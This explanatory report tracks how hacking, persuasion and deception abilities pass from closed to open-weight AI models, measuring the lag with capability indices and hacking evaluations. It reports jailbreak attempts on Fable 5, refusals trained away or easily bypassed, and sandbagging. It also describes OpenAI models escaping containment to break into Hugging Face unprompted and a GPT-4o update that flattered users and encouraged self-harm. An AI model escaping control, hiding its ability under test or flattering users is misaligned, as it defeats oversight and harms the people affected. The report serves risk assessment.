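# How hacking, persuasion and deception capabilities spread from closed frontier AI models to open-weight models

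## Open and closed models, and the capabilities at issue

The most capable AI models are usually closed, meaning that the company that trained them keeps them on computers it controls and everyone else sends requests over the internet. Other developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and alter. These open-weight models tend to reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones do. For most abilities, such as translating or writing software, that is good for users. Hacking, persuasion and deception are harder cases, because the company behind a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off, but nobody can do that once someone has downloaded a copy.

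### What weights are, and what publishing them allows

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between those units. Training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. The result is a very long list of numbers. Anyone with that list and enough computing power can run the model as its developer does. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing.

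GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion weights and uses 40 billion of them to produce any one token (a word or a piece of a word), according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Z.ai put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, under a licence that permits commercial use. It did not disclose the data or methods behind GLM-5.2. "Open-weight" is therefore a better name for such models than the common term "open source".

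A developer may keep a model entirely to itself, offer it inside an app, let outside programs query it through an application programming interface (API), or let customers train it further through the API. In all these cases the developer keeps the weights, and the model counts as closed. The distinction that matters for misuse is whether outsiders can download the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists what changes when they can: more people have access, they can customise the model and run or retrain it locally, and the developer can no longer withdraw it or monitor what they do.

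The developer of a closed service can check who its customers are, filter inputs and outputs, look for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, and replace the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

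A government can cut off access to a closed model, which it could not do to GLM-5.2, but this control can be very blunt. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that access returned at the end of the month.

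### The developers

In late 2026 the main closed developers are the American companies Anthropic (the Claude family, which includes the Opus, Fable and Mythos models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). The main open-weight developers are the Chinese companies Z.ai (GLM), Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found that the year's largest and best open-weight models were Chinese with only rare exceptions, such as Nemotron, from Nvidia, and Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines.

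The newest open-weight models are very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. Metavert's *Open-Weight Models* lists DeepSeek's V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion and the largest Qwen3.8 at 2.4 trillion. It adds that few organisations can run models of that size, so most people use them through a provider's API.

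The split between open and closed models doesn't necessarily follow nationality either. OpenAI publishes some weights, and the Chinese developers sell hosted access alongside their downloads. Beijing's support for openness is also conditional. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that when Xi Jinping called for open source in July 2026, his next point was about security and controllability.

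### What open weights are good for

That same month an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with commercial closed models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters do not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face's business is built around open models and it had the hardware ready, so its experience will not apply to every organisation. But any organisation that is not allowed to send its records to a third party has the same reason to want a model in-house.

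Cost is the most obvious attraction of open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cost of one long run of a hacking test at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far in the test, so these figures don't cover the same work. On tasks that both models solved every time, which is a fairer comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. All of these figures are based on advertised prices.

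Some safety research consists of tracing what happens inside the network, which open models allow and closed providers do not offer at any price. Casper and colleagues credit the January 2025 release of DeepSeek's R1 with making a near-frontier model available for independent safety research. ("Frontier" here means the best performance that any publicly known model has reached at the time.) Bengio and colleagues add that open models benefit people who could never afford to train their own, such as developers adapting a model to a minority language. The maker of a downloaded model also cannot change or retire the customer's copy, which might have helped Fable 5's users in June.

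Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) makes the argument from competition most fully. Many companies, including OpenAI and Google, signed this open letter of 24 July. They argue that open weights create rivalry among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, lower prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that developers cannot control a model once it is published and that modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3, when officials in Washington were considering action against open models.

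Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He accepted the signatories' points about access, competition and customer control. He disputed their claim that wide access makes everyone safer, and wanted pre-release tests to settle that question. Both sides have commercial interests at stake. Their disagreement is narrower than the public argument suggested, because it concerns only models that can do serious damage.

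The analogy with open-source software, where many readers find many bugs, is weaker than the signatories suggest. A programmer can read source code and correct the faulty line, but nobody can yet read a model's 753 billion numbers that way, and a corrected model helps only those who choose to install it. The European think tank CFG points out that openness generally makes ordinary software more secure, but with a model it also lets users remove the safeguards.

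### Hacking, persuasion and deception

Misusing a model for **hacking** means using it to break into somebody else's computer system. This involves finding a flaw in software, writing an exploit (a program or input that uses the flaw to make the system do what the attacker wants), and carrying out the attack, from first gaining access to stealing data or causing damage. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another, so AISI tests them separately. It uses short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), as well as simulated networks that the model must attack unaided. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

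**Persuasion** is changing what people believe or do, such as how they vote, what they buy or whether they send money. It doesn't require false statements, and advertisers and health campaigns do it routinely. Someone misusing a model for persuasion would want to produce many messages, tailor them to each target and hide where they came from.

**Deception** means causing a false belief. The target may be the public or the people who test and supervise the model. Deceiving the public serves fraud and impersonation and overlaps with persuasion. It can also be part of hacking, as when a phishing message tricks an employee out of a password. In testing, Bengio and colleagues use "sandbagging" for a model performing below its ability, possibly to avoid restrictions, and they report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Few criminals would seek that trait. It is mainly a hazard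 for whoever relies on the model, though an agent that disguises its purpose could also help a misuser evade a closed service's monitoring.

### Ability, propensity and harm

The phrase "dangerous model" can refer to a model's ability, its propensity or the harm it causes, and people who disagree about open weights often have different meanings in mind. Ability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to bring it out. Propensity is how often the model does it unprompted. Harm requires a victim, so it depends on much more than the model.

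For misuse, a model's ability matters most, because a misuser will ask it for harmful help. Training a model to refuse affects its propensity, and users who hold the weights can usually train the refusals away. AISI met only occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro and got past them with little effort. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a closed model can be judged as customers use it, with monitoring and filters in place, but an open one should be judged by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it after further training. This advice is somewhat more credible because Z.ai, which publishes frontier models itself, co-wrote it.

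A model's propensities matter most in the deception of overseers, which a model does without being asked. Developers who build on a model's published weights also inherit its propensities along with its skills.

Tse and colleagues treat harm as depending on a model's ability, the setting in which it runs, the people who use it, and how well society can absorb the damage. There can be a wide gap between ability and harm. A model that completes one of AISI's simulated networks has shown hacking ability, but what it would do to a well-guarded company remains unknown because the simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

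When Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion in July, it did not know which model was behind the attack. The source was known by August. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, a closed developer, had escaped the closed environment meant to contain them. They broke into Hugging Face without any criminal instructing them to. Hugging Face lost control of some internal datasets and credentials but found no tampering with the public models on its site.

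### How an ability spreads

The usual route from closed to open has four steps, and the recent history of hacking ability illustrates each of them.

1. **A closed model shows the ability first.** In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. At this stage the developer decides who gets in. Both companies make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploits, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes.

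2. **A follower reproduces it.** Z.ai had its next model, GLM-5.3, practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By the reckoning in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements from a research group that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 stood where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. That puts it level with the closed models from before the April jumps.

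3. **The developer publishes the weights.** This is a decision, and the developer can delay it or decide against it. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners tested it, and then released it.

4. **Users adapt the model and run it.** In October Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. They produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. They did it to measure the danger, so this too is evidence of ability and not of harm.

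Real cases don't always follow this order. Sometimes an open model reaches a capability first. Govrin reports that Kimi K3 entered a web programming leaderboard in first place, just ahead of Fable 5. A thief could also go directly from the first step to the last by stealing a closed model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

A misuser can already try the closed service instead of waiting for an open model with the same capabilities, but must get past its safeguards. A method of prompting a model that bypasses them is called a jailbreak. Anthropic reported that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company expects that somebody eventually will find one, and doubts that any provider can make a model fully resistant. It therefore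 relies on catching abuse quickly, and keeps customers' data for 30 days to help it do so. The jailbreak that apparently prompted the June shutdown was a narrow one. According to Anthropic, it found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Someone who misuses a closed service gets the newest capabilities immediately, but only until the developer notices. Published weights can be used indefinitely without monitoring, though their capabilities are older. A victim may be unable to tell which kind of model was used. Hugging Face had the intruder's full log and still could not tell whether it had faced a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and it turned out to be neither.

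## How the lag between models is measured

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, it reported test results level with those of closed models about two months old. A week later CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published its own tests of the same model and put it about eight months behind. Neither result is necessarily wrong, because the two organisations chose different tests. Most disagreements about whether open-weight models are catching up come from choices about which tests to use, which models to compare, what period to cover, and whether to measure the gap in months or in points.

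### Months and points

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day. On a chart of performance over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the closed and open-weight frontiers, and the score gap is the vertical distance.

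How a lag in months translates into a gap in scores depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If closed models gain 10 points a year and open models follow six months behind, the score gap is 5 points. If closed models speed up to 20 points a year and open models stay six months behind, the score gap doubles to 10 points. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi makes this point about Moonshot's July 2026 model, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now".

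Defenders mostly need the lag, because it measures how long they have before a capability seen in a closed model is available to anyone. The score gap better measures how much stronger the tools available to closed developers' customers are today.

The lag can be measured only after an open-weight model matches an older closed one, so it doesn't show how long matching today's best closed model will take. If frontier progress has just sped up, the score gap widens the same day, but the lag may not reflect this for months.

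### Putting many tests on one scale

Both measures need a scale that works for years. A single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) rarely does, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a set of school mathematics competition problems was too easy to separate GLM-5.2, which scored 98%, from Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview, which scored 95%. On a harder test, rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

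Item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had sat different exams, deals with this problem. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. In CAISI's version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of results. A task that only strong models solve is rated as hard, and solving it raises a model's estimated ability more than solving an easy one. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

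CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.16. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 and the stronger model's are 3.16, which is a chance of 3.16 / 4.16, or about 76%. The same lead raises a 10% chance to 26% and a 90% chance to 97%.

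In May 2026 CAISI scored V4-Pro at 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. Opus 4.6 led V4-Pro by almost exactly the 200 points in the example. GPT-5.5 led it by 460 points, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4-Pro's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

The most widely cited scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which according to Epoch AI's *Overview* combines 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach behind it. The ECI formula has one more term than CAISI's, a slope α for each benchmark:

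expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score) and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope describes how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

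An ECI point therefore has no fixed value in odds, unlike a CAISI point. Eight ECI points multiply the odds by about 1.9 on WeirdML and by about 5.4 on ARC-AGI. The scale is also arbitrary, since Epoch AI defines it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model can score low while being very capable in its own field. A general index is thus a weak guide to any one skill, including hacking, persuasion and deception.

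### General ability since 2023

In late 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at about a year. That fit the early period, when DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag since January 2023 had averaged about three months, with a gap of 7 points on the ECI. The 90% intervals were wide, at 1.1 to 5.3 months and 0 to 14 points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points.

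Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described this as a slight widening. Such a small difference is weak evidence that the lag grew, since four months is well within the earlier interval and the method had changed. The 2025 estimate used the horizontal distance at each level of ability, whereas the 2026 estimate used the distance on each day, which kept growing until a better open-weight model was released.

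In September 2026 Epoch AI published scores for models released up to mid-August. The table uses these scores to calculate both measures by the same rule for nine open-weight models, each of which had the highest score of any open-weight model when it was released. The lag is the time from the release of the first closed model with a higher score to the release of the open one.

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI | Score gap (points) | First closed model above it | Lag (months) |
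|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 9.6 | o1-preview | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | o1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | o3 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | o3 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 7.7 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 |
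| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 10.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2 were both about 10 points behind the best closed model when they came out, but V3's lag in time was half as long. Closed models had passed V3's level only recently, because OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had just raised the frontier from 130 to nearly 143 in about three months.

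Kimi K3 halved the score gap that GLM-5.2 had left a month earlier. Measured in months, however, the lag has changed little since spring, because GLM-5.1 had nearly the same lag when it came out in April. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July but scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July, so measuring to the weights' release adds 11 days to the lag. These figures are approximate, because the 90% interval for K3's score runs from about 155 to 160, and at the frontier's recent rate of progress each point corresponds to almost a month.

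### Why 8 points came out as four months

Since September 2024, the closed frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap is a lag of nearly seven months (8/14 of a year). Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months for early 2026.

Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat an older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model can therefore count as caught up even if its best-estimate score is a point or two lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

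That leaves about one month, some of which could be due to rounding. The frontier also jumps when companies release models, so using an average speed to convert points into months is only approximate. The scores also change as new results come in. Recalculating the same five months with the September scores gives a gap of about 9 points instead of 8.

The lenient rule shortens the measured lag for models that have taken few tests, because their scores are more uncertain and more easily count as tied with a better model's. Under this rule K3 would probably tie with GPT-5.4 Pro, which held the record until 23 April, and K3's lag would fall from 4.4 months to under three. Both rules are defensible, and the lenient one suits a defender who wants to know the earliest date at which the capability might have been available. For judging a trend, keeping the same rule from year to year matters more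 than which rule is chosen.

### Public and private tests

Anyone can download a public benchmark, including the developers whose models it tests. Its questions may end up in the training data, which is known as contamination, or a developer may keep adjusting a model until it does well on that kind of question. The questions in private benchmarks are not released.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks from the first half of 2026, nine public and eight private, sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. It measures the lag as the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later. About 110 such measurements gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private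 ones. On both kinds, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has grown since.

Estimates for individual models differ in the same direction. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models mostly on well-known benchmarks. V4-Pro was 2.2 months behind on that index, close to DeepSeek's own figure. CAISI got eight months with tests that included two DeepSeek could not have trained on, and ECI scores imply eight and a half. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index, but CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and ECI scores imply a lag of nearly seven months.

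Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the software-rewriting test, which CAISI wrote and has not published. That result is hard to explain unless GLM-5.2 was tuned at least somewhat to familiar tests.

But contamination may not be the whole explanation, because private tests also tend to contain different kinds of tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found a lag of four months on the Intelligence Index and at most eight months on the tests of METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. UK AISI suggests that open-weight developers may optimise harder for mainstream benchmarks, or that their models may be worse at long tasks. CAISI's testing supports the second explanation. In late 2025 it found Kimi K2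 Thinking behind even the older Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks that require many steps. The available data are not enough to determine how much each cause contributes.

The private figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, and closed models have received some of the ARC-AGI questions through their APIs. Both would make the closed models look better and the lag look longer. Private testers also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. The true lag on unfamiliar work is probably longer than the public tests suggest, but 8 to 10 months could be somewhat too high.

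### Other choices that move the estimate

Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out a model's full ability, makes a model look worse than it is. The risk is greater with open-weight models because the tester often has to set them up, and underrating them makes the lag look longer. GLM-5.2's scores on CAISI's mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI guarded against larger errors by running the weights on its own servers and first reproducing some of Z.ai's published results.

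Token limits can also lower the scores of trailing models. CAISI gives each model a fixed token budget per task, and a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer may run out. Developers' own results often have the opposite bias. thezvi notes that all of K3's published scores come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol (the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of that month) use in similar tests. Comparing models at equal cost would give different results again, because open-weight models usually cost less per token. Equal token budgets are the fairest test of efficiency, but an attacker who is willing to wait can get more out of a model than a capped test shows.

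The choice of comparison model can change the conclusion. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted K3's wins on the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. K3 beat Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, on 30 of them, OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 19, and Anthropic's newest, Claude Fable 5, on 12. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied mainly on rankings from the evaluator Arena, including K3's first place in web programming. That first place was a real result, but it covered only one skill, and K3 was still 5 points below Fable 5 on the ECI.

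Delays in testing usually make the lag look longer. In October 2025, Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and other recent open-weight models, so it warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was.

Unreleased models are a harder problem, because nobody outside the company can correct for them. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public results, and closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons. A stronger internal model widens the true score gap immediately, but it lengthens the true lag only by the time that passes before a public model reaches the same level. For example, if a company had a model as good as GPT-5.4 Pro three months before that model's release in March 2026, K3 would have been more than seven months behind the internal frontier rather than 4.4 months.

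Epoch AI's September scores leave out Mythos Preview, but CAISI tested it, which gives a rough idea of how much a missing model can matter. It scored 80% on the software-rewriting test, barely above the 78% of GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, so leaving it out probably made little difference for capabilities other than hacking. That may not be true of models that no outsider has tested. hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, reports that Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, built mostly on internal benchmarks, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, so even a published internal score would not show where a model stands on the public scale.

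Most of these biases make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. These include contamination, maximum-effort scores, weaker comparison models and unreleased closed models. Poor set-up, tight token budgets and slow testing make them look further behind. About six months seems a better estimate than three for the general lag behind the public frontier in mid-2026, though a range of four to nine would be reasonable. thezvi also guessed six months for K3, with a minimum of four.

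### When the gap closed

The lag shrank most clearly from mid-2023 to January 2025. UK AISI found this trend, and it also appears in the 17 benchmarks. On the ECI, the lag fell from over a year for reaching GPT-4's level to about a month for R1. The decline was uneven. Llama 3.1 had almost caught up in July 2024, before the reasoning models reopened the gap.

The gap between open-weight and closed models did not generally narrow over the next year and a half. On the ECI, open-weight models that set a record between May 2025 and June 2026 lagged by roughly three to seven and a half months, compared with one month for R1. The score gap grew from 3 points at R1's release to more than 10 at GLM-5.2's. The main exception is the Intelligence Index, on which the lag fell from nearly ten months for DeepSeek-V3 to between two and three and a half months in 2026. That result deserves less weight because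 the index relies heavily on public tests and is calibrated to today's hard ones, on which older models' scores cluster near the bottom.

Kimi K3 may have started another period of convergence in July 2026. An index that the blogger datamager built with item response theory shows the open and closed frontiers closer then than at any time since early 2023. On the ECI, however, the score gap was smaller in July 2024, January 2025 and July 2025. K3 was closer to the frontier than the open-weight models of the previous six months, but further from it than R1 had been. One release is weak evidence of a trend, because a single new closed model can reverse it. Hacking has followed a different course from general ability. AISI measured a hacking lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

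## Hacking: what the tests of open and closed models show

In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, stalled about a third of the way through "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a small company network. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, can take over better-protected simulated networks about as often as a leading closed model from June. Open-weight models became much better at hacking in those few months, but they did not clearly get closer to the frontier, because closed models improved about as quickly.

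### Narrow tasks, exploits and ranges

Narrow tasks each test a single skill. Many are capture-the-flag problems, in which the model must break into a program or website to find a hidden string of text. AISI compares open and closed models on 70 narrow tasks, which it grades by how much experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years of experience in security, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

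Tests of exploit development start from a known flaw and measure how much control a model can gain from it. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. According to CAISI, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The lower levels of the scoring scale require the model to make V8 run the faulty code and crash. At higher levels, it must read and write memory that should be out of reach, and then control the order in which the program runs its instructions. The top level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

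ExploitBench sets 16 milestones for each flaw and scores a model by the percentage of all milestones it reaches. A model can therefore score fairly well without ever building an exploit that takes over its target.

A cyber range tests a whole attack. The model has to find its way through a simulated network, combine many steps and recover when one fails. Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each of 32 steps right and could never retry, it would finish 72% of its attempts. At 95% per step it would finish 19%, and at 90% only 3%. A failed step matters less in real runs because models do retry, but this compounding is one reason two models can perform similarly on narrow tasks but very differently on a range.

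### From 2025 to the April jump

In 2025 the gap between open and closed models depended heavily on the test. CAISI gave seven models two sets of security tasks late that year. On CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications, GPT-5 and Opus 4 both scored about 66%, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 50.5%. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5%, ahead of the slightly older Opus 4 at 46.9% but far behind GPT-5 at 73.5%.

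*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks the model solves half the time. This time was just over three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, two closed models from February 2026. The open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. Among models released since 2024, the task length the best model could handle also doubled every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

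In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex's figure rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers reran it with 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed. At the recent rate of progress, a gain of that size would take about ten months. Open-weight models may not benefit as much from extra tokens. But if they do, an attacker who runs a six-month-old model with many tokens could achieve as much as one who runs the newest model with few.

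Closed frontier models then improved sharply in April. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

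### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models in July. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for hacking. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 on both kinds of test but V4-Pro only on the narrow tasks.

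The narrow-task result seems fairly solid. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. The result is weakest at the top level of difficulty, which has only eight tasks, so each one counts for 12.5 percentage points. AISI puts less trust in the range results because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

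Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, ran GLM-5.2 on short technical tasks, multi-stage attack scenarios and open-ended research on real targets. The model did best on the short tasks.

CAISI reached the same estimate as AISI's narrow tasks, using different tests. It judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. It also compared GLM-5.2 with newer closed models on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges:

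| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GLM-5.2 was 9 points behind Opus 4.8 on the capture-the-flag challenges and 17 points behind on exploits. Among the closed models, GPT-5.5 was the best at capture-the-flag and Mythos Preview was clearly the best at exploits. CAISI tested the closed models with their external filters switched off, so the scores compare what the models can do. An ordinary customer of a closed service would get less help with the filters on.

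### Kimi K3 and the hardest exploits

Kimi K3 came closer than GLM-5.2 to closed frontier models in general ability, but it remained far behind them in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

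The difference was greatest at the top level, arbitrary code execution. K3 did not achieve this on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. All of K3's points came from lower milestones, such as crashing V8. The Decoder suggests one possible reason is that closed services block most requests for exploits, so a model trained on closed models' answers would learn little about exploits.

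It's hard to express this gap in months. The comparison was with the newest closed models, whose average was well above the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview two weeks earlier. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the two reports, so the set-up may have changed, and small differences between the reports mean little. K3 was probably still somewhat below the level that GPT-5.5 reached in April.

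On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The four models that had done so before were all closed, and the best two had succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

These ten runs imply a longer lag when measured by the average run than by the best one. K3's average was close to the 16 steps AISI had recorded for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. K3's one complete attack came only about three months after Mythos Preview's first. The best run matters more to an attacker who can try repeatedly, though a single success could easily be luck.

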